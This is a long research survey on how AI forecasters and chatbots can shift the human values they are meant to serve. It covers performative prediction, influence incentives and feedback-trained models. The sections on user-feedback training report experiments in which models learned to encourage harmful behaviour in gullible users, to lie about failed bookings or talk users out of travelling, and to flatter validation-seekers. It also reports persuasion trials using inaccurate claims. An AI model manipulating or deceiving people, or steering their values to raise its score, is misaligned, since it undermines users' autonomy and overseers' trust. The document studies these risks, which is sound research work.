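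PR(f) = v(1 − v) + (v − f)².

The first part measures disagreement, which a forecaster with influence can reduce. The second part is the gap between the forecast and the share who approve. Here the forecaster does better by accepting a larger gap in exchange for less disagreement.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that this can happen generally. They construct problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily wide margin. In their example, this happens once the sensitivity exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. For squared error, retraining therefore reliably converges to the highest-risk model when the sensitivity is between 0.5 and 1, a range that includes the response of 0.8 above.

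The developers might not notice that retraining increases the error, because each update improves the fit to the data they already have. Suppose they start by forecasting 100% approval and find that 90% approve. On those data, a forecast of 90% would have had an error of 0.09 instead of 0.10, so they switch to it. Approval then falls to 82%, and the error rises to 0.154. They retrain to forecast 82%, and the error rises to 0.189. The error keeps rising with each update until the forecast reaches 50%.

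Perdomo and colleagues did prove that stable and optimal models can't be too far apart:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point changes. In the running example L is 1, so the two forecasts can differ by at most ε. That is 40 percentage points with the mild response and 80 with the stronger one, which leaves room for almost anything. Miller and colleagues make the same complaint about the bound, that in many settings L is so large that it excludes nothing.

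Weak influence doesn't remove the problem either. With the mild response, 50% is both stable and optimal only because that response is symmetric between approval and disapproval. If approval were ten points lower at every forecast, so that v = 0.2 + 0.4f, the stable forecast would be 33.3%, with an error of 0.222. Forecasting 0% would give the lowest error, 0.20, and would shrink the approving minority to 20%. An AI that minimised performative risk would therefore shrink the minority without any instruction to suppress its opinion.

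Real models make different predictions for different people, so the most accurate model need not make everyone alike. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can be recast as two groups of equal size. If the forecaster predicted 50% for both, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people would approve. The forecaster may raise the forecast for the young and lower the one for the old by the same amount, and each point away from 50% moves that group's approval by 0.3 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are then 64.3% for the young and 35.7% for the old. The optimal forecasts are 75% and 25%, which exaggerate the real difference but also widen it, with actual approval at 67.5% and 32.5%. The forecaster lowers its error by making people more predictable from the information it has about them. This means making them more uniform if the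 only information is that they belong to one society, but it can mean setting the generations further apart if the data also include age.

A fairly easy response is to stop scoring the forecaster on individuals. Ghenis's tests compare a predicted percentage with the percentage in the survey, so their scores leave out the disagreement term. On that measure, the table's 50% forecast has no error and its 100% forecast is ten points off. This works for a published forecast of national opinion, but not for an assistant or recommendation system that adapts to each user, because such a system has to predict individuals. Scoring percentages also doesn't solve the problem that several different forecasts may each come true.

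### Learning a population's values and steering them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to be good at performative prediction, which they call learning and steering. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how poorly θ fits people as they are now, and a developer lowers it by learning. The term in brackets is the effect of changing the people. In the population with v = 0.1 + 0.8f and a current forecast of 50%, a new forecast of 100% has a first term of 0.50, since half the population disapproves and the forecast is completely wrong about them. The second term is −0.40. A system that only learns would never pick this forecast, but one that minimises the total would, because of the second term.

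How much steering can achieve depends on how far the forecaster can move people. In 2022 Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this, performative power, which the survey restates. For a population U of people u, and a set F of actions that a firm could take,

P = the largest value, over actions a in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's data under current conditions, z_a(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action a, and dist is the distance between the two. So P is the average change that the firm could cause with its most disruptive action. In the example, let dist be 1 if a person's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Moving the forecast from 50% to 100% raises approval from 50% to 90%, so P is at least 0.4. With the mild response, the same move would raise approval to 70%, a change of 0.2. If everybody ignores the forecaster, P is zero.

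Under suitable conditions, a firm that fits its model to current data falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times its performative power, P. A firm with no performative power gains nothing by steering and can improve only by learning. The survey compares such a firm to one in economics that has to accept the market price, as opposed to one that can set it. A weak AI aligned to a value forecast differs from a powerful one in the same way.

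Competition among AIs may do less to limit their influence on people's values than economic results on performative power suggest. In the simple model that Hardt and colleagues studied, a monopoly has the most performative power, the ability to personalise predictions increases it, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none. Competition limits power in this model because people can leave a firm that imposes on them, but it is not obvious that anyone would leave an assistant for gradually changing their views. If competitors also aligned their systems to the same forecast, trained on the same surveys, their influence would add up.

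Researchers have measured the performative power of search engines by experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results and found that consistently moving a site down from first place could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. Under some assumptions about how visitors reach a shopping-comparison site, they estimated that Google could influence about 30% of its traffic. The theory behind such estimates assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's, which is reasonable for searches over a short period but not for moral opinions, which people take from one another. A trial that gave an AI's advice to a random thousand people wouldn't measure the effects of those people talking to their families, or of everyone getting the same advice at once.

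The measurement problem also affects developers who want the optimal model, because they have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has used. If every prediction came from one fixed model, the effect of the predictions can be impossible to separate from the effects of the facts they were based on, so the survey recommends recording predictions and, where possible, randomising them. With other methods, developers try a series of models and observe the results. For human values, this would mean giving different people different forecasts to see who changes their mind. Retraining needs no such deliberate experiment, which is a decent argument for aiming for a stable model even though its error is higher.

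Researchers disagree about whether to use a forecast's influence or remove it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe Khosrowi's distinction between an "appraisal" view, which welcomes influence when its effects are good, and a "mitigation" view, which tries to counteract it. Khosrowi criticizes both. Under the first, the modellers' values can shape a model so much that nobody has reason to believe it, while the second may give up real benefits. When the forecast is of human values, people would first have to agree on what counts as a benefit, which the forecast was supposed to help them decide.

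### Forecasts over decades

Nearly all the evidence about performative prediction is mathematical. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) found few real-world experiments and no dataset that records how a real population responds to a range of models. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and in some cases unethical. Most experiments add an invented response to an ordinary dataset. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used real credit records but assumed a formula for how loan applicants would adjust their finances to improve their chances of getting a loan. The theorems are sound, but nobody has measured how sensitive a population's values are to an AI's forecast, so we don't know which column of the first table would apply.

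The basic framework also treats the response as a single step. Developers deploy a model, and the population moves to D(θ) and stays there until they deploy the next one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't specify how long the step takes. Drivers may adapt to a navigation app within hours, borrowers may take years to adapt to a lending rule, and values can take a generation to change.

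Brown and colleagues have developed a version for gradual change, in which the next state of the population depends on its present state as well as on the model. In the simplest case only a fraction of people respond in each period. Suppose that a tenth of the population reconsiders the practice each year, and that those who do respond mildly. If v is this year's approval, next year's is

0.9v + 0.1(0.3 + 0.4f).

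Suppose also that approval starts at 40%, where it would have stayed without the AI, and that the developers use each year's survey result as the next year's forecast. Approval is 40.6% after one year, 41.2% after two and 48.4% after thirty. The forecast is never off by more than 0.6 of a point, which is less than the sampling error of most national surveys. Anyone checking the forecasts annually would judge them excellent and the AI harmless, although the AI had changed the views of more than 8% of the population. Looking at the whole thirty years wouldn't show whether the AI caused the rise either, because ordinary trends in the General Social Survey look just like it.

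In this version, developers can aim for the model with the lowest long-term risk, which is its average loss on the population that would emerge if they kept using it forever. Long-term risk ignores everyone who lives before the population settles. The mathematics also relies on conditions under which the final population doesn't depend on the initial one. Those conditions exclude value lock-in, where an early state becomes very hard to leave. They also exclude the population that follows the majority, where the difference between a first forecast of 49% and one of 51% would determine what everyone eventually thought.

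Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention another effect that the framework doesn't capture, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. When experts classify people, the people change in response, and then the categories have to change too. The distribution map can represent any change in how many people approve of a practice, but only if the question keeps its meaning. If an AI spent decades addressing people as members of the five groups in Ghenis's projection, some would come to see themselves that way, others would reject the labels, and new outlooks might form that fit none of the groups. The forecast's error would then be hard even to define, because the survey meant to check it would be based on divisions that people no longer recognised.

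## An AI that acts on its forecast: side effects and incentives

An AI can change what people value without gaining anything from the change. *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum post about value drift, imagines a viewer called Gail who likes archery, crafts and ukulele covers of game music. A video site records these interests before Gail watches anything, and it keeps recommending videos that match them, even if Gail's tastes change. Three months later, Gail is preparing for an archery tournament and finds the ukulele grating. The recommendations caused both changes, but neither improves the system's score, because its target is still the original interests.

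Influence of this kind is a side effect. An AI has an influence incentive if changing people's values would improve its score under its objective. Side effects can be large and harmful, but there is no general reason for them to grow as the system gets better at its task. An influence incentive provides such a reason, because changing people is one way to do the task well. An incentive is also harder to correct, because if developers block one way of changing people's values, a capable system still gains by finding another.

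### A goal whose content the AI can change

Suppose designers tell an AI to serve human values, whatever those turn out to be, because nobody can write them all down in advance. Those values depend partly on people's surroundings. Everyone gets hungry, yet attitudes to food differ greatly between countries, and American opinion on same-sex relations changed much faster than any inherited trait could. A powerful AI changes people's surroundings through the advice it gives and the institutions it helps to run, so it helps determine which values it will be serving. Its goal doesn't specify which of the possible values people should end up with.

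How much freedom this gives the AI depends on how far it can change people's values, which nobody knows. It would at least have the methods that parents, schools, religions and advertisers already use, and those have produced very different societies from the same human biology.

An AI told to serve human values can change those values and go on serving them. Similarly, a taxi driver who has promised to take passengers wherever they want to go can talk one of them into a nearer destination and still keep the promise. A capable AI may resist changes to its own goal, but this wouldn't prevent the problem, because the goal of serving human values stays the same when the values change. The resistance applies to cases like an AI built to cure malaria, which has reason to refuse a modification that would make it care about chess instead, since it would then cure less malaria.

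In the running example, 35% of people now approve of a practice, and 40% would approve later if the AI left their opinions alone. The AI must set one rule for everyone, either permitting or banning the practice. Its score is the share of people whose later values agree with the rule.

| What the AI does | Agree with the rule by their later values | Agree with the rule by today's values |
|---|---|---|
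| Leaves opinion alone and permits the practice | 40% | 35% |
| Leaves opinion alone and bans it | 60% | 65% |
| Raises approval to 90% and permits it | 90% | 35% |
| Lowers approval to 10% and bans it | 90% | 65% |

If the AI leaves opinion alone, its best option is to ban the practice, which scores 60%. By first raising approval to 90%, it can permit the practice and score 90%, so its influence incentive is 30 points. A survey taken afterwards would find nearly everyone content, even though only 35% would agree with permitting the practice by today's values and more than half the population would have had to change their minds.

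The AI could score just as well by turning people against the practice and banning it. Its goal favors neither society, so it would choose between them based on something its designers never considered, such as which campaign takes fewer resources.

This argument depends on when the AI measures people's values. If its goal referred to the values people held on a particular date, the AI would gain nothing by raising approval. But it would keep serving those values even if people had good reasons to abandon them.

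### Whether influence makes people more predictable

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann argues that predictive systems with enough influence push people's values towards being simpler and easier to predict. A firm that can steer its customers can profit by making their behaviour more predictable, for instance through higher advertising revenue. In her example, an AI assistant that has to guess what its user would like to eat could guess right more often by narrowing the user's tastes until they always asked for a burger and fries. She also cites studies in which recommendation platforms favoured popular items and made what people saw more alike. Ammann considers such value changes illegitimate because people have little part in them and little chance to correct them.

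A commenter on the essay who had worked on preference shifts in recommender systems objected that a system might do better with users whose tastes keep changing than with predictable ones, as long as the changing tastes are easy to reward. Most recommenders also optimize only for the next click, and clickbait can get that click while leaving the user harder to predict afterwards. On this view, the growing sameness that Ammann describes is mostly a side effect, much as television changed how people spent their evenings without anyone planning it.

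The commenter also thought that performative power, a measure of how far a firm can move people, puts too much of the blame on firms that choose to exploit it. Even a well-meaning designer would have trouble specifying which changes of values are acceptable. The commenter thought the danger is better described in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward over many steps. The user is part of the environment in which the system acts, so the system can reach high-reward situations by changing the user. If the designer mistakenly rewards some bad changes, training will favour them.

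Ammann is right about a system scored on its squared error for each individual, which can lower that error by making people more predictable. The commenter is right about a system scored on satisfaction. Suppose one user always wants the same rare dish, which the assistant can find half the time. Another wants something different every day but enjoys nearly anything. The first user is perfectly predictable, but the assistant would score better if it made that user's tastes like the second's. In general, a system scores better by shifting people toward values that are easy to score well on, and those needn't be simple or stable.

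Ammann largely agreed with the reply. She said the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it. But she added that whether influence counts as a side effect depends on what one counts as the optimising system. A recommender may optimise only one step ahead while the business around it plans much further ahead. If AI ran more and more of the economy, people could face sustained pressure on their values even though no single system was planning it. She also doubted that anyone could reliably keep AI models out of that economic setting.

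### Incentives that training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already tested in experiments whether a system that looks one step ahead stays harmless. The paper studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. It calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

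Suppose the AI in the running example plans as if approval of the practice will stay at 40% whatever it does. It bans the practice, because 60% of people would agree with a ban and only 40% with allowing it. People then grow up under the ban and think worse of the practice, so approval falls to 30% and agreement with the ban rises to 70%. The AI has gained ten points of agreement by changing people's values. The incentive to do so was present but hidden, since the AI would have made the same choice if opinion had not changed.

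A survey showing that approval fell could not establish whether the AI had planned the fall, because approval might fall just as far either way. To find out whether an incentive is present, developers would have to compare the system's score when people's values respond to the system with its score when those values are held fixed. They could then test whether training exposes the system to that incentive by training two versions, only one of which learns from the later effects of its actions, and checking whether that version changes people's values more.

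Krueger and colleagues ran comparisons of the second kind in very simple settings. In one, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent trained to maximize only its current-round score should defect every time, and with a standard training method it nearly always did.

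The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but the selection step favoured learners that had invested in future rounds. Some short-sighted agents also learned to cooperate without selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another common method, agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, apparently because they tended to repeat their moves and so wrongly attributed the benefit of cooperating in the last round to cooperating in the current one.

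Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which each recommendation increased readers' interest in its topic and affected which kinds of reader came back. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra influence appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a recommender had to predict fairly well to exploit the incentive. The readers' responses were built into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that changing the training method can increase a system's influence even when the objective stays the same.

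This makes it less reassuring that recommenders look only one step ahead. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender performed best over a year selects among them in much the same way, even if it trained each version to maximise the chance of the next click.

To remedy this, the researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner invested in one copy, the next learner there got the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Rotation would be even harder for an AI that serves a whole society, because there is no second copy of the society to move it to.

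Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system rewarded for keeping opinions unchanged would gain by suppressing a good argument.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

Developers already train chatbots on how users react to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that people gave to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. The developers used this model alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety. The signal was flawed because users tended not to react well when the chatbot refused a request, even if refusing was right.

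Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. One experiment comes close to an influence incentive in the full sense. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could get better ratings by persuading users to go ahead. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. It also measured users' decisions, not lasting changes in their values.

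They also found that a chatbot can learn to influence only some of its users. In simulated therapy conversations, 2% of users were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and behaved properly with the rest. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, helped little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but a booking assistant trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of wanting to travel.

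The chatbot could target gullible users because it could identify them from their background information. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a chatbot can't tell users apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Half the posts were by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

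For every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the model became three to four points more likely to tell at-fault posters that they weren't to blame. With no validation-seekers, it stayed close to the untrained model's 34%, so the change came from the users' wishes rather than from training itself. Asking for honesty reduced the effect only slightly. In the runs where a quarter or half of users sought validation, the model became an average of 13 points more likely to clear at-fault posters who made no request, and 11 points more likely to clear those who asked to be told if they were wrong. When training conversations stated what the user wanted, the model mostly flattered those who sought validation.

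Standard tests for flattery mostly missed the change in both experiments. A general benchmark may therefore also miss a model's influence on values, particularly if the model influences only a few people.

Neither experiment tested whether a message shaped by simulated reactions works on real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did so on a small scale. They trained two open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, whom GPT-4o-mini played using 20 personas. In the election task, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the better of two methods won about 55% of contests against its untrained version, while the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. On social media, the same method raised that share from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions,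 and in 56% of 925 comparisons, people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. The effect is real but modest, and choosing between descriptions of electronics is very different from forming a moral view.

Feedback also lets people's values shape the model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on synthetic ratings, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that a chatbot could move towards its users' values without trying to influence them, so a developer who saw the chatbot and its users agreeing more closely would have to find out which had changed. The study didn't test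 whether the altered models then changed anyone's politics.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained on real users' behaviour to predict their reactions and whether they would return. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only to win the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from using a balanced mix of signals. Choosing replies for agreement and similar signals also made users seem less distressed, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users writing less about themselves. They report that a version trained on the balanced mix brought more real users back in a live trial. Although this is a company's study of its own product, and returning to an app is a habit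 rather than a value, the trial shows that training on predicted reactions can change what real people do.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked more directly for effects on values, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A Claude model rated how far each user was handing their moral judgement to the chatbot. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe. In moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, often about a partner or relative, and rarely argued with it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could weaken their judgement, so training on those ratings would reward such conversations.

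The study found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But its method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone who had come to share the chatbot's values and therefore had no regrets.

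## Models and experiments on AI and human values changing each other

Randomised trials can detect a change of view that people haven't noticed in themselves. Researchers ask people for their views before and after a conversation with an AI, then compare any change with the change in a control group that talked about something else. These trials mostly measure how much an AI can change people's views in one sitting. To study how people and AI influence each other over years, researchers have so far relied on simulations, mathematical models and records of chatbot use.

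### How far one conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and earned bonuses for success, moved them about 8 points. Of the people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

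Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AIs' advantage mostly to how much they said. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A change of opinion after talking to an AI is therefore poor evidence that someone has found better reasons for their view.

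In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Policy attitudes and small donations aren't values, though. Someone may come to support a policy because an AI has told them about its effects, while caring about the same things as before. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to values by studying moral judgements. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of these conversations, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view of the act if the person's rating was above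 5, and for a stricter one if it was below. In the other half, it made small talk. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

The first three rows of the table compare people with a control group. The last two show changes from people's own first ratings.

| Measure | Straight after | Later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitude, after talking to an AI | +12.9 points out of 100 | +1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
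| Policy attitude, after talking to a human | +7.3 points out of 100 | not detectable | 5 to 10 months |
| Gift from a £1 bonus, after talking to an AI | +21.3 pence | not detectable | about 4.5 months |
| Moral rating, chatbot argued for leniency | −0.50 on a 9-point scale | −0.67 | 2 weeks |
| Moral rating, chatbot argued for strictness | +1.25 on a 9-point scale | +1.48 | 2 weeks |

In a September 2026 follow-up that they had not preregistered, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the original effect on policy attitudes remained. Teng and colleagues found that the full effect on moral ratings remained, but over a much shorter period of two weeks. They describe the effect as growing over that time, although the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

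The design of the Hong Kong study also makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot changed people's ratings. People whose first rating is unusually high or low tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without a chatbot. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, this tendency would look like persuasion. The control rounds would not show it clearly, because the researchers averaged high and low first ratings together. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

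Even if the effect is real, a change in how people rate one act doesn't establish a change in their values. Someone who judges the manager less harshly may care about fairness as much as before but have heard a possible excuse. The overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared after two weeks. So neither trial shows a lasting change in values.

The trials also differ from an AI that acts on a value forecast. Their chatbots were told to persuade, whereas a forecaster might influence people without trying. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when they knew about the bias. But participants in the trials talked to the AI only briefly, while people might consult a deployed system every day. An effect that fades within months could still matter if the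 next conversation renews it. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Nine centuries of simulated people

Value forecasts may look a century ahead, and no trial can run that long. *ProgressGym* uses language models in place of people. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, it further trains a small and a large Llama 3 model from Meta on texts from that century. It then tests each model with 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews, and summarises the answers in 19 numbers. These numbers are used to measure how similar any two models' values are.

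An AI under test meets the stand-ins in chronological order and learns from their preferences. In one task it only has to keep up with the current century's values. In the forecasting task, it scores better the closer its own values come to those of later centuries. In both tasks, the next stand-in is trained on real historical texts and doesn't depend on what the AI told the previous one. If the AI urged the seventeenth-century stand-in to give up religion, the eighteenth-century stand-in would be the same as if it hadn't. Ghenis also assumed in the survey tests that the AI doesn't affect later values.

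The co-evolution task drops this assumption by retraining the human stand-in on the AI's output as history moves on. The two scores are

Forecasting: Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Co-evolution: Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(sₙ)⟩.

Here φ gives a model's 19 numbers, the angle brackets measure similarity, and ŝₖ is the stand-in trained on the real texts of century k. The forecasting score compares ŝₖ with θₙ, the AI at step n, and the co-evolution score compares ŝₖ with sₙ, the stand-in that the AI has helped to shape. For each m, the AI gets credit for the best match from century m onwards, so a match with a late century counts more often than one with an early century.

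This scoring treats later values as better. In the co-evolution task, an AI that pushed medieval people straight to present-day values would score very well, however it did so. But the task does include the AI's influence on people's values, which the forecasting task can't.

The developers compared methods that align the AI to the latest preferences with methods that extrapolate the trend in preferences. One of the latter extends the trend in a straight line for one century, and another fits a curve and extends it two centuries. The developers combined each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but without a separate reward model. The table shows the best score for each combination.

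| Method | Forecasting, RLHF | Forecasting, DPO | Co-evolution, RLHF | Co-evolution, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest values | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Extend a straight line by one century | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Extend a curve by two centuries | 29.5 | 30.1 | failed | 39.0 |

"Failed" means that training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions too badly for the developers to evaluate it. Extrapolating improved the forecasting score with RLHF but made it slightly worse with DPO, and the best forecasting score came from a method that doesn't forecast. Extrapolation had the best co-evolution score, but only by 0.3 over a method that just follows. With DPO, the method with the worst forecasting score had the best co-evolution score. This weakly suggests that a system's skill at predicting a fixed history is a poor guide to how it will affect one it can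 change.

The developers call these results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They also concede that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Each stand-in began as a modern model, so its medieval views were added on top of modern ones. Retraining a model on an AI's output may also be nothing like how a person takes in advice. The experiment shows how one could test a forecaster that affects its subjects, but it is too early to use the scores to choose a method.

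### Beliefs that an AI hands back to the people it came from

*ProgressGym*'s developers were worried about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way AI could cause it without anyone intending to. In the proposed loop, chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again from people who now hold them more firmly.

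In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step, each person measures it again, with some error, and tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its announcement partly reflects their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident than they should.

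Let N be the number of people plus the one AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to a person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight a person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group almost certainly never settles on the truth. Below that threshold it almost certainly does. With 100 people, it is enough for each side to give the other slightly more than a tenth of full weight.

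Above the threshold, confidence is multiplied by more than one each time it goes round the loop, while real evidence accumulates steadily, at one measurement per person per step. The confidence therefore soon outweighs the measurements. Whatever the group happened to believe early on, when everyone had little evidence, becomes a near certainty that later evidence cannot change.

The model's results depend largely on assuming that people never realise the AI learned from them, and that there is a true answer they can measure. Moral questions may have no such answer, or people may have no way to measure it. The model would then give no grounds for calling the final belief false, but it would still explain how an early accident could turn into a firm conviction. Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million strangers may sway someone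 less than a talk with five friends, so the weights could shrink as N grows.

They also simulated the loop with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing 100 people and an expert they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions based on Reddit posts about questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The expert saw everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and each person then updated their view. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. On one topic, they started out split around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and finished around 0.9. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

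Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lay in the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

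This is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because a new version can differ from the old one in many ways, any of which might change what people use it for. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, the estimated change after a new version was negative for all six measures of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. Less variety of topics also doesn't imply less variety of opinion, because people who all ask about abortion may disagree about it completely. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and call for randomised trials.

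### An assistant that remembers people's old values

In the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, everyone shares one AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and also influences them. They represent values as a point in a space with many dimensions. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's model of them, and E the values that would serve that person best under present conditions. With one person and one assistant, the model has two equations:

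V̇ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Ṁ = λ(V − M).

A dot over a letter means its rate of change. In the first equation, a person's values move towards the assistant's model with strength α and, because people learn from experience, towards E with strength w. In the second, the assistant updates its model towards the person's current values at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", reasoning that people trust an assistant that matches them closely and so let it influence them, but in the equations α measures only influence.

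Suppose that conditions change steadily, so that E moves a distance v at every step. People follow, but at a distance, which settles at

v(α + λ)/(λw).

The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. If the assistant has no influence (α = 0), people end up 0.04 (20 steps) behind E, where experience pulls them forward by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 per step. At the default influence, the assistant also pulls its user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step, because its model always trails the user by 0.02. To keep moving at 0.002 per step, the user now needs a pull of 0.004 from experience, which doubles the distance behind E to 0.08 (40 steps).

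The distance between the assistant's model and its user is v/λ, or 0.02, whatever the value of α. So someone who checked how well assistants understood their users would get the same answer whether the assistants had no influence or a great deal. Trust doesn't correct the problem either, because people in this model rely more on an assistant the better it matches them. At the default settings, they would hand it 99.8% of their tasks in either case.

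The doubling is exact only if E keeps moving in one direction. In their simulations, Tomašev and colleagues mostly let E wander at random. If the steps are the same size and there is no other noise, the two equations imply that people would typically be about 0.006 from E without the assistant's influence and 0.008 with it. The influence still does harm, but much less than when E keeps moving in one direction.

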